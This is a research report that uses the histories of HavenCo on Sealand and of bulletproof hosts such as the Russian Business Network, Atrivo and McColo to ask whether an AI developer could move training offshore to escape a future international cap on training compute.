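# Data havens and bulletproof hosting as precedents for offshore AI compute

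## Data havens, bulletproof hosts and the question about AI training

A data haven is a place that combines good computer infrastructure with permissive law, and people use it to keep data or run services that their own states restrict. Bulletproof hosting is a related business, though its operators usually don't claim that the law protects them. They rent out server space, knowingly accept abusive customers, and help them stay online despite complaints. Companies have sold both kinds of service for at least two decades. Seized databases, company papers and founders' recollections show in some detail what kept these businesses running and what stopped them.

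Several researchers have proposed an international agreement to limit how much computation a developer may use to train an AI system. If states adopted one, could a company ship its chips to a country outside the agreement, or to a platform at sea, and keep training there, much as illicit web hosts kept hosting? This report calls such a move offshore compute evasion, whether the developer goes to another jurisdiction or outside all of them.

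In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt to AI development works only if it covers every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, others might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are for rivals that start behind, whereas a leading developer that moved abroad would start level because it would bring its own staff and methods, provided it could also get its chips there.

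### From privacy threat to cypherpunk aim

The term "data haven" came out of the privacy politics of the 1970s. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, describes how governments worried about large databases of personal information each set standards for the databases inside their own borders. Some companies responded by shipping computers and storage media to countries with looser rules. A German association of detective agencies decided to relocate its database to Luxembourg. *The Debate on Trans-Border Data Flows* (1978), published in the trade periodical EDP Analyzer that April, reports that supporters of controls said they did not want to hold up legitimate business data. They were worried about personal data on one country's citizens being held in another country with little or no control.

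The earliest use of "data haven" that Grimmelmann could find is in a 1976 US government report, which applied it to a domestic practice: agencies subject to freedom-of-information law kept their records with exempt agencies or private partners. The best-known early account of an offshore data haven is a spoof feasibility study published in September 1978 by Adrian Norman, a British management consultant. It described "Project Goldfish", a data storage service for clients worldwide, modelled on Swiss banking. Norman warned that small countries would offer data havens as they already offered tax havens.

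States could not change a haven's laws, so many restricted the transfer of personal data to jurisdictions with weaker privacy rules. A 1995 European directive required every member state to do so. Britain had been slow to legislate. According to *The OECD Data Protection Guidelines*, a history of these rules, Britain ignored two official committees and finally acted under commercial pressure, presumably because British firms feared being excluded from exchanging data with stricter countries.

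By then novelists had the idea. William Gibson put a data haven on a space station; Bruce Sterling's *Islands in the Net* (1988) gave the business to Grenada, Singapore and Cyprus; in Neal Stephenson's *Cryptonomicon* (1999) the sultan of a small oil-rich island supplies the absence of regulation while the heroes supply the cables. (The phrase also has a harmless sense, which World Wide Words' *Data haven* records: a secure site for backup copies.)

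The other group to take it up was the cypherpunks, a loose association of technically minded libertarians who held that widespread encryption would make government restrictions on speech unenforceable. In July 1993 a member of their mailing list asked what a data haven was. Swank (1993), in *Data Haven" def*, looked up "haven" in Webster's dictionary and answered that a data haven was "some entity where data can be placed" with some assurance of protection. This definition did not require a haven to be a country, and in 1994 Timothy May, another cypherpunk, wrote of havens "offshore in cyberspace". May had released BlackNet in 1993 as a proof of concept for an anonymous market in information that governments would like to prohibit. The cryptographer Dorothy Denning objected that such systems would lead to tax evasion, money laundering and contract killing. Cypherpunks either welcomed these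 consequences or thought the gain in freedom justified them.

The meaning of "data haven" had therefore reversed. The privacy commissions of the 1970s wanted to protect individuals by restricting the flow of data, and havens were places where data could escape those restrictions. The cypherpunks also wanted to protect individuals, but they saw havens as a way to do it by letting data flow freely. Two of them launched HavenCo in 2000 on a wartime platform in the North Sea that its occupants claimed was a sovereign state.

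### The two promises of a bulletproof host

HavenCo's founders wanted a law that permitted what they did, but most bulletproof hosts have operated without one. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) defines bulletproof hosting as hosting whose operators knowingly enable customers to serve abusive content and actively help keep it online. The customers run phishing sites, distribute child sexual abuse material, or operate command-and-control servers, which send instructions to botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

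That definition contains two promises. The first is permission, which means that the host will not throw a customer off for abuse. The second is resistance to takedown, which means that the customer's service stays up when somebody tries to remove it. Early hosts such as the Russian Business Network and McColo served criminals directly from their own networks, and a customer could expect both. Later hosts did not always offer both. MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in 2018, mainly sold permission. Its customers paid in advance and bore the loss if the company that owned a server switched it off early, so most rented for short periods and treated servers as disposable. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that "agile abuse enabler" would be a better name for such a firm than "bulletproof".

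The distinction between permission and resistance also applies to AI. A state outside an agreement could grant a developer permission by passing no law. Resistance would be harder to provide because it depends on suppliers in other countries. Most of the evidence from hosting concerns the promise of resistance.

### What a host depends on

Any hosted service, lawful or not, needs a site, power, machines, Internet addresses, a route to the rest of the Internet, a way to take payment, staff, and a state that tolerates it. Somebody controls each of these. A landlord can end a lease, and a utility can cut the power. Manufacturers can refuse to sell machines, and larger hosts can refuse to rent them. Regional registries, which allocate Internet addresses, can take them back. Banks and card networks can refuse to process customers' payments. Police can arrest staff at the site or, failing that,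 when they travel, and the host state can stop tolerating the service.

Every need is therefore a possible point of pressure, but only some are chokepoints, meaning suppliers or services that many operators depend on and few can replace. A host that can rent from any of several hundred companies loses little when one refuses, but a host with one cable and one generator can be shut down in an afternoon. Pressure points also differ in how quickly they take effect. A service stops at once without power or a network route, whereas a host that cannot collect payment may keep running for months on its reserves.

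The route needs explaining because the best-known attacks on bulletproof hosts went through it. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, which are networks that each have one operator and announce their own blocks of addresses so that other networks know where to send traffic. Networks connect through transit, in which one pays another to carry its traffic to and from the whole Internet, or through peering, in which two exchange traffic directly, often without payment.

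A small host might have one block of addresses and pay two upstream networks, A and B, for transit. Both networks pass the host's route announcement to their neighbours, which pass it on in turn, and soon routers across the internet have two paths to the host. If A drops the host after complaints, it stops passing on the announcement, and traffic shifts to the path through B, usually within minutes. The host's customers may notice nothing, but the host now depends on B alone. If B drops it too, the servers keep running, but nobody outside can reach them until the host finds a third network willing to take it.

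If the host also peers with another network, C, then C will hand over traffic from its own customers, but it will not ordinarily carry the host's traffic to everyone else, because nobody pays it to. When an upstream network refuses to carry a host's traffic, people in the trade often call it "depeering" even if the link was paid transit, though "disconnection" is more accurate. McColo went offline in 2008 because its upstream networks disconnected it.

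### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Specialised chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" computing to mean the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

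The usual measure of a run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data thus takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues list two real models of about that size, DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10²⁴.

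A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁹ FLOP per second reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, 10²⁵ in under 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116 days. A cluster a tenth as fast takes ten times as long to reach the same totals. A limit on total FLOP therefore applies to a small, slow operation as well as a large, fast one, at least in principle.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines it for enforcement as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so everything above it needs verification. A model's total depends on which compute is counted. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds the compute for later fine-tuning to that of the original model. For a distilled model, which is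 a smaller model that learns from a larger one's output, it also includes the larger model's training. Rules like these stop a developer from declaring one big run as several small ones.

Two laws already use thresholds, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. They stand beside two of the proposals as follows.

| Training compute | Where | Status | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
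| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | proposal | approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | proposal | ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | law | presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | *Keep the Future Human* | proposal | registration with a US agency |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California SB 53 | law | duty to report critical safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework |
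| 10²⁷ FLOP | *Keep the Future Human* | proposal | ban |

Neither law forbids a training run of any size. The European duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so moving the servers would not avoid them. A developer willing to stay out of the market could not be bound this way, so a ban on training needs another means of enforcement. In Aguirre's example, the US government's ban would cover every company that is based in the United States, does business there, or uses chips made there. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement, and would have members assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against forbidden development in those states. Like the privacy regulators' response to the first data havens, both approaches control what a haven has to import.

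Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, and an offshore site could be correspondingly smaller. This is why their draft restricts research on training algorithms as well as training itself. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

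### No cap yet

As of the end of November 2026, no treaty limits the size of a training run, so the question about offshore AI training is hypothetical. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that their proposed agreement lacked political will. Autumn 2026 brought many proposals but little law. On 30 November, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Inspectors would need access to the model to measure perplexity, whereas they can look for chips and power lines from outside a building.

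The same day, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible US legislation that would slow frontier AI development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and outlaw superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

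There is less AI governance at the international level. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, and a summit in Geneva in June 2027 may take up the idea.

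Whether a cap could hold is disputed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* argues that a global pause could last a decade or more. It grants that a small run on a single computer may be impossible to detect, but argues that going well beyond current frontier models would require an evader to commandeer hundreds of thousands of chips and deceive the world about their use for months or years. Amodei's reasons mostly concern whether a pause is wise, while the Mint article's claim depends on how long a large operation can keep its suppliers and stay secret. The hosting business has a long record that bears on the question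 of suppliers.

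## HavenCo on Sealand: a data center that claimed its own law

Every host needs a state that tolerates it, and HavenCo's founders thought they had found one in Sealand, a disused gun platform in the North Sea. Grimmelmann reconstructed HavenCo's history from British government files, company papers and the founders' post-mortems. His account of the last two years relies mostly on one founder, Ryan Lackey, who had fallen out with the platform's occupants by the time he told his story.

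### Roughs Tower and its legal status

Britain built Roughs Tower in 1942 as one of four anti-aircraft forts off the Thames estuary. Its deck measures 120 feet by 50 and stands on two concrete towers, which rest on a flooded pontoon on the seabed. The nearest port, Felixstowe, is about seven miles away. About 120 men lived inside the towers during the war. The government abandoned the forts in 1948.

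In the mid-1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio broadcasting, and unlicensed "pirate" stations tried to avoid it by transmitting from ships and old forts outside Britain's three-mile territorial waters. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran a station from a fort that turned out to lie inside the limit. A court fined him £100 in November 1966, and on Christmas Day he moved to Roughs Tower, a platform further out. He left four men there with three days' food, and a British lifeboat took them off after seventeen days. In April 1967 he took the platform back from a rival station, and his men then drove off its boarding parties with petrol bombs. Officials offered him £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. On 2 September 1967 he declared the platform the independent Principality of Sealand, with himself as prince.

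The court ruling that Sealand's supporters like to cite came a year later. In May 1968 Bates's son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged father and son under the Firearms Act, and in October the court held that it had no jurisdiction. Admiralty jurisdiction covered British ships anywhere and foreign ships within three miles of the coast, but Roughs Tower was neither a ship nor within three miles of the coast. Parliament could also make law for British subjects wherever they were, and had done so for murder, bigamy and treason, but the judge read the Firearms Act as applying only within ordinary territorial limits.

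The judge found that Parliament could have legislated for the platform but had not, which did not amount to finding that Sealand was independent. Officials drafted a bill to close the gap, but at a Cabinet Office meeting that November they concluded that Bates was doing no actual harm so far as anyone knew, that the Ministry of Defence had no use for the fort, and that nothing justified force or special legislation. For the next two decades Britain's position was that Sealand was neither part of the United Kingdom nor a state. Bates kept his platform because evicting him was not worth the trouble. That is a weak basis for a data haven, because a successful one would become a nuisance to other governments.

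Britain closed the legal gap in October 1987 by extending its territorial waters from three miles to twelve. Sealand replied that it had already become a sovereign state, so the extension did not apply to it. Grimmelmann thinks international law favours Britain. The law of the sea permits a twelve-mile limit and also gives coastal states jurisdiction over artificial structures on their continental shelf. Courts had already upheld the right of the United States and Italy to stop people from setting up artificial islands off Florida and Rimini.

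Sealand's claim to statehood would have been doubtful even if Britain had been willing to accept it. The best-known test, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. In 1978 a court in Cologne ruled against a German who wanted to give up his citizenship on the ground that he was now a Sealander. It held that a man-made platform was not territory, and that people who took Sealand nationality while pursuing their interests elsewhere were not a community. The ruling on territory is the more debatable of the two, since people have lived on the platform for decades. It is harder to argue that Sealand had a community, because Grimmelmann finds that the number of permanent residents was almost always four or fewer, not the 30 to 40 the court assumed.

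No state recognized Sealand, though recognition might have made up for some of this. In 2000, the British consulate in New York told a journalist that Britain did not regard Sealand as a state, and the US State Department said there were no independent principalities in the North Sea. The British tax authority said the same year that the platform was under British jurisdiction for tax purposes. HavenCo therefore opened on a site that Britain claimed but had chosen not to take.

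### What HavenCo planned and what it ran

Lackey, an MIT dropout, met Sean Hastings at a cryptography conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998. Hastings, a programmer working on online gambling, already had a small data haven company there. But Anguilla banned gambling and pornography, and a court order could close a company. The two men considered various Pacific islands and building land on an underwater bank off San Diego before settling on Sealand. The Bates family would provide the platform in return for a stake in the company and a series of payments.

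The founders projected that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. A more modest summary of the plan forecast $25 million in profit for that year. They hoped to eventually take the company public at a value of $500 million. They planned to sell what their website called freedom from regulation, though they ruled out spam, hacking, child pornography and drug money. Their intended customer was a company that wanted to keep its records out of reach of a subpoena. *Wired*, which put HavenCo on its cover in 2000, illustrated the idea with an imaginary Berlin construction firm. If a court official came to the firm's office and demanded a year's email, the staff could truthfully say that the email was not there.

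HavenCo planned redundant links to several countries, with satellite as a backup, because Britain might cut a cable. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and the company that provided service through it later went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection of the time. At that rate, one gigabyte takes more than 17 hours to send. The low capacity also made the link easy to overwhelm with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with junk traffic until real requests no longer get through. HavenCo sometimes lost days to these attacks.

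The publicity about security was less accurate. The founders told journalists that the servers would sit in a nitrogen atmosphere inside one of the towers, so that an intruder would need scuba gear, and that four heavily armed guards would always be on duty. HavenCo admitted in 2002 that there was no nitrogen. It did not let visitors go down the tower because they would have seen that it held hardly any servers. Much of the time, the only people aboard were one or two employees.

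By Lackey's count, HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. *Sealand and HavenCo Part II*, a shorter account by Grimmelmann on The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that it never had more than a dozen at a time, but this figure comes from the same research and so doesn't independently confirm Lackey's. In 2002 the company told a reporter that it had been profitable since 2001. Lackey later explained that it had only covered its cash costs, not counting debts that would fall due later. Hastings and his wife Jo, another founding director, had left by the end of summer 2000.

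Bad service and high prices explain some of this shortfall. The cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that space on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable space on land. The product was also flawed, because a court that cannot reach a server can still order the company that controls it to hand over the data, and can jail managers who refuse. The Berlin firm's answer would have failed once the judge questioned it further. To be safe, a customer had to move its whole business out of the court's reach along with its data, and Sealand had no room for that.

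Gambling businesses had to set up a company in any country where they wanted to take payments, and they usually then rented servers there too. Other potential customers found that some ordinary country already allowed what they wanted to do, since American law was permissive about speech and the laws of several European countries were permissive about gambling. The Tibetan government in exile, which HavenCo had publicly named as a client, later used a host in Arkansas. Outright criminals had little reason to pay for legal shelter when they could rent a server with a stolen credit card. That left HavenCo with the few customers who cared enough about legality to pay for a different law but had no assets or managers in a country whose courts could punish them.

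### How the company ended

HavenCo's contract with the Bates family, written on the assumption of quick profits, required large scheduled cash payments to Sealand that the company could not make. This did no harm at first, because Michael Bates, who had become regent when his father's health declined, was also, according to Lackey, HavenCo's chief executive. An informal understanding let the company miss payments until the autumn of 2001.

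Then an adviser to the family took an interest in the company. According to Lackey, the adviser pushed for expensive and unreliable changes to the network, wanted his girlfriend in Britain to handle customer enquiries, and worried that HavenCo was damaging Sealand's campaign for recognition. Lackey objected on security grounds to letting an outsider see the enquiries, but the family sided with the adviser. Lackey began to add services without telling them, including an anonymous remailer, a program that forwards email after removing the sender's identity.

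Lackey broke with the family in May 2002 over a proposal to stream films. Alex Tan, a Malaysian entrepreneur, had run a website that offered films on demand without permission until the film industry shut it down. He now proposed to buy DVDs and stream each one from Sealand to a single viewer at a time. An American court had already found a similar music service to be a clear infringement of copyright, but Sealand belonged to no copyright treaty and could have set its own rules, which made the proposal a good test of a data haven. The adviser warned of bad publicity, and the family refused because they feared that the United States would press Britain and that Britain would then press Sealand. Lackey complained that HavenCo was now more restricted than an American Internet provider, and he decided to leave.

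In November 2002 the two sides agreed that Sealand would take over the company, restructure and begin paying its debts, and issue investors and employees the shares that HavenCo had never given them. Lackey would resell HavenCo's services from dry land. He handed over administrative access to the servers. He says that the family broke the agreement within five days, locked him out, and kept personal computers that he had left on the platform. He also said that they owed him $220,000 and that HavenCo had been effectively "nationalized". When a reporter asked, a Sealand representative said that Lackey had no valid visa to return.

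Michael Bates disputes this. He told the journalist Nate Anderson in 2011 that he too had put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and received almost nothing for it, and that he had lost trust in Lackey as Lackey became more secretive. Lackey admits the secrecy. Both men agree that HavenCo was behind on its payments and that the handover began by consent. They disagree about whether the family then broke its side of the deal, and no court has heard the evidence.

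The family tried to keep the business going but removed much of what had made it a haven. The new HavenCo prohibited anything contrary to international law or custom, and by 2007 its terms also ruled out copyright infringement and any pornography that would be illegal in the European Union. Most of the people who understood the system had left. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, HavenCo was running from London rather than Sealand by 2006. Its website went offline in 2008. The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, collected over $20,000 in 2007 towards buying the Sealand platform, but this was far below the family's price and the talks failed.

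### State power or too little law

*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, argues that HavenCo's challenge to government failed because states control intermediaries, especially banks. As Grimmelmann summarises their argument, a state does not have to board the platform if it can reach the companies that HavenCo and its customers need. Jonathan Zittrain, another legal scholar, made the same point about Internet service providers.

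Grimmelmann accepts this but thinks it is incomplete. He points out that HavenCo offered its customers an escape from national law but was never against law as such. It needed international law to protect Sealand from other states, and Sealand's law to protect HavenCo from Sealand. He finds that Sealand's law hardly existed. One version of its constitution provides for a tribunal, but the tribunal only advises the sovereign, who then decides, so HavenCo would have had to take its complaint about Michael Bates to Bates himself.

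HavenCo also could not easily sue in another country. A foreign judge would first have had to claim authority over Sealand, and if Sealand had to answer for seizing HavenCo's property, it could also have to answer for what HavenCo's customers did. Winning would therefore have destroyed the protection from foreign law that HavenCo sold. Lackey said that a lawsuit would probably settle the question of sovereignty the wrong way. In a 2012 post for the Social Media Collective, Grimmelmann wrote that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little".

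Each explanation fits part of the record. The gambling sites that had to incorporate where they took payments support Goldsmith and Wu, as does Lackey's conclusion that sovereignty is worth little without banks. The refusal of the film service also fits, because a state's power over an intermediary had an effect before anyone used it, although the intermediary was Sealand itself. Grimmelmann's history records no bank that dropped HavenCo on a government's orders and no network that disconnected it. A provider's bankruptcy caused the two-month outage, and denial-of-service attacks caused outages that lasted days. Payment blocking against offshore gambling is a better test of how much damage a bank can do.

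Grimmelmann's explanation, that Sealand had too little law, fits HavenCo's last months best, but the business was already in trouble by then. By November 2002 it had few customers, a poor connection and debts it could not pay. An honest court on Sealand might have got Lackey his money, but it could not have brought him customers, and the other side would have sued for the missed payments. The lack of law explains why the founders and investors lost the company much better than it explains why the company was worth so little by then. Serious customers may have stayed away because a platform run by one family looked unreliable, as Grimmelmann could reply, but his own discussion of the weak demand is mostly about price and customers' exposure to courts at home, which is closer to Goldsmith and Wu's position than to his.

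The evidence supports a simpler account than either, in which HavenCo was a badly run, expensive service in a market that was small from the start because states could punish the customers without touching the host. When a promising but provocative customer appeared, Sealand turned him away, and soon afterwards it took over what was left of the company. No government shut HavenCo down. Britain never boarded the platform, blockaded it or cut its cable, so nobody knows whether the founders' defences would have worked. They had written that a blockade would be hard to maintain and that negotiation could end it. If someone attacked, their last resort was to switch off the servers, perhaps destroy them, and refund the customers, which would have satisfied a government that only wanted the material offline.

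### The tenant's exposure to the host

The founders' business plan listed breach of contract as the only risk from their landlords, the Bates family, and judged it unlikely because HavenCo would control Sealand once it occupied the platform. Instead, moving in gave the family more power over the company. Before the move, Hastings and Lackey could have gone to another island, so the family had good reason to offer attractive terms. Afterwards, the company's equipment, reputation and sales pitch depended on one place, while the family could still reject a customer or refuse a visa. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment it cannot move and the other can then demand better terms. The usual remedy is a contract that an independent court will enforce, which a data haven's customer gives up.

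HavenCo had reason to be wary of Sealand. In August 1978, a group led by a German lawyer who held a Sealand passport seized the platform while Roy Bates was away. Bates retook it by helicopter a few days later and put the intruders on trial. He presided himself, and one of his own men served as their defence counsel. He fined the lawyer 75,000 marks and held him for several weeks. When the German government protested, Britain answered that the platform was outside its jurisdiction. Britain's restraint later made Sealand attractive to HavenCo, but it also meant that nobody would help a person locked up by Sealand's ruler.

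It was also clear early on that the family's interests differed from HavenCo's. The family wanted other states to recognise Sealand and wanted to stay on reasonable terms with Britain. Roy Bates told an American radio interviewer in 2001 that they would do nothing anti-British. Sealand's head of security said around the same time that Britain would not let a foreign power take the platform, so he was relying for defence on the state whose law HavenCo was supposed to avoid. When fire broke out in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter flew the only man aboard to hospital. Because the family relied on Britain for rescue and defence, it had little reason to quarrel with Britain over HavenCo's film business, particularly when HavenCo was behind with the rent.

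In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann concludes that a data haven is not viable, or at least not in the form of "legal arbitrage through the smallest nation possible". He contrasts Sealand with the oil-rich sultanate in *Cryptonomicon*, which could withstand offending other countries and would scare off other businesses if it cheated one of them. A state like that is a stronger protector and probably a more reliable host. But it also has far more trade and diplomatic ties for other governments to threaten, so its ruler would protect a data haven only while it was worth more to him than the trouble it caused.

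A tenant has more leverage over its host if it pays well and can leave. HavenCo was in arrears and couldn't leave, because its location was what it sold. A developer that moved its AI chips to a host state could presumably pay much more, which might persuade a ruler to withstand considerable foreign pressure. But if the two fell out, the state's police could seize thousands of valuable chips, whereas HavenCo left very little equipment for the Bates family to keep.

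## Disconnection by upstream providers: the Russian Business Network and McColo

HavenCo prepared for a government to cut its cable, which never happened, but several bulletproof hosts lost their connections in 2007 and 2008 when the networks that carried their traffic stopped doing business with them. The best documented case is McColo. By most estimates, its disconnection cut the world's spam by more than half in an afternoon, though spam recovered about four months later.

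### What happens when a network drops a host

When an upstream network drops a host, it stops passing on the host's route announcements and sends its neighbours a withdrawal, a message that the path through it no longer exists. A neighbour with no other path deletes the host's addresses from its routing table and sends withdrawals of its own. Once the last upstream network drops the host, routers around the world discard any traffic for those addresses.

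When upstream providers disconnect a host, its machines keep running and it usually keeps its IP addresses. It can announce the same addresses through any other network willing to carry them, and its customers come back online without changing their settings. Disconnection therefore hurts a business only to the extent that outsiders need to reach it. A phishing site earns nothing while it is unreachable, but a computer can keep processing data it already holds with little loss.

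The standard precaution against disconnection is to buy transit from more than one network, as Levy (2013) advised in *Global view of Internet Peering*, a talk for the American network Hurricane Electric. McColo had two upstream providers, one of which was Hurricane Electric.

### The Russian Business Network

The Russian Business Network (RBN) rented out web servers from St. Petersburg. *Shadowy Russian Firm Seen as Conduit for Cybercrime* (Krebs, 2007), a Washington Post report published on 13 October 2007, described RBN's customers as phishers, spammers and distributors of child pornography. Security firms thought groups using RBN were behind about half of the previous year's phishing, and one of these groups had stolen about $150 million from bank accounts. RBN had no website of its own. Applicants got in touch through instant messages or obscure Russian-language forums and had to prove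 they were not police, usually by showing that they were actively stealing data. A dedicated site cost about $600 a month, roughly ten times the usual price.

Customers got stability for that money. Shadowserver, a group that tracks malicious software, ran samples of it on isolated test machines. Its report *AS40989 RBN AS RBusiness Network* counted 2,859 samples that contacted RBN's network, which ranked tenth by this measure among the 1,447 networks in the group's records. Other criminals' servers regularly moved between providers, but one password-stealing program at RBN kept the same server for almost four months, and another kept its server for about nine. RBN did not act on Shadowserver's takedown notices.

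RBN had little to fear from the Russian police. Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, told Krebs that RBN sold only hosting and did not itself break the law. Its customers mostly chose foreign victims, so nobody filed the complaint that Russian police needed to investigate. Some foreign Internet providers had begun to block RBN's addresses for their own users, but most were reluctant to block a whole network.

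The network went offline within four weeks of Krebs's article. Shadowserver puts the time at about 21:00 UTC on 6 November 2007. Higgins (2007) reported in *Russian Business Network Disappears* that researchers at the security company Trend Micro noticed the missing address blocks about six hours later. RBN then seemed to acquire seven blocks of Chinese addresses, but these too were unreachable within two days, according to SC Media's *Russian Business Network disappears again after move to China*.

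It is fairly clear that upstream networks had left RBN by then. The Washington Post's *Most sophisticated cyber criminal networks* (2007) reported that several of its main upstreams had cut ties and that RBN had given up most of its addresses. SC Media added that the last upstream left after the press reports. RBN had probably decided to abandon its old network, since a host that hoped to return at the same addresses would have kept them.

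The upstream providers' reasons for leaving are less certain. The most detailed account comes from Don Jackson, a researcher at the security company SecureWorks, in ASIS's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008). He said that RBN's main route to the rest of the world ran through the London data center of Tiscali, an Italian-owned provider, and that Tiscali cut it after Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency prompted it to. An insider had given RBN two days' notice, so it had a plan ready and was soon running again on Chinese addresses. When that network went down, RBN moved to servers in countries including Turkey, Saudi Arabia and India. In ASIS's account, the Russian authorities then forced it to close altogether. An unnamed American analyst working in Russia said that publicity had made RBN too embarrassing for the Russian government to tolerate. The article quotes no British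 or Russian officials, so both the British prompting and the Russian order remain unconfirmed.

It was also unclear at the time what had happened in China. Matthew Richard of VeriSign's research arm told SC Media that RBN probably had not switched off the Chinese network itself, because customers had been using it the evening before. He suggested that an upstream provider there might have noticed its new client, but he was not certain. Richard Cox of Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, thought that RBN had never been in China and had registered the addresses as a smokescreen.

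Many of RBN's former customers seemed to find new hosts quickly. Three days after the disappearance, Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) reported that many of the operations had reappeared in China and that similar content had turned up in Turkey and Taiwan. Paul Ferguson of Trend Micro had also seen suspicious activity in Asia but told Higgins that he could not tie it to RBN. Some customers already had other hosts. One piece of malware that Shadowserver tested in March 2007 fetched some of its parts from RBN and others from Intercage, a host in northern California.

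We therefore know what happened to RBN but not what caused it. Press reports, a British police agency and the Russian state may all have contributed, and losing its upstream providers may have closed the business or only made it move. It is much clearer who acted in the next two cases.

### Atrivo and McColo

Spamhaus called Intercage, which also traded as Atrivo, the largest American host of command-and-control servers and related malware. Brian Krebs wrote about the company in 2008, and IRE (2008), an American association of investigative reporters, credits his work with persuading the company's upstream providers to disconnect it. They did so in late September, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008). IronPort, an email security company owned by Cisco, saw spam fall significantly, but it returned to its previous level within three days as others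 took over the business.

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose. Investigators said that many of its command-and-control servers had started out at Atrivo, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. McColo used American addresses, but Spamhaus believed the people who controlled it were in Moscow. Krebs spent four months collecting security companies' evidence about McColo, and on Monday 10 November he sent it to the networks that provided more than 90 percent of its connection. Claburn's (2008) *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* reports that Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric told Krebs the company looked into it, saw the scale of the problem and ended all its connections to McColo "within the hour". Global Crossing, the other upstream provider, also withdrew but would not comment. IronPort saw McColo's connection go down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 11 November.

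Spam fell at once, although most of it had not come from McColo's own machines. *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs 2008) explains that the servers there controlled botnets of hundreds of thousands of infected home and office computers, which sent the messages. The security company Marshal8e6 estimated that three of the botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, had been sending nearly 70 percent of the world's spam. After the cutoff, the infected computers kept running but received no instructions. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines 2008) reports that another company, FireEye, had seen more than 450,000 of them trying and failing to reach their control servers.

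On Saturday 15 November, McColo came back online through a connection bought from Giglinx, a reseller, which linked it to a San Jose router belonging to the Swedish network Telia. The servers had never left their building and still used the same addresses, so infected computers that kept trying those addresses could connect again. Spamhaus saw the bots send spam again. FireEye estimated that Rustock's operators might have regained control of between 10,000 and 15,000 of roughly 100,000 infected computers. *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet* (Kirk, 2008) reports that the operators also used the time to safeguard their networks, presumably by giving the computers the address of a new server elsewhere. Telia cut the connection after complaints. Spamhaus says this took a few hours, while FireEye says it happened on the Sunday.

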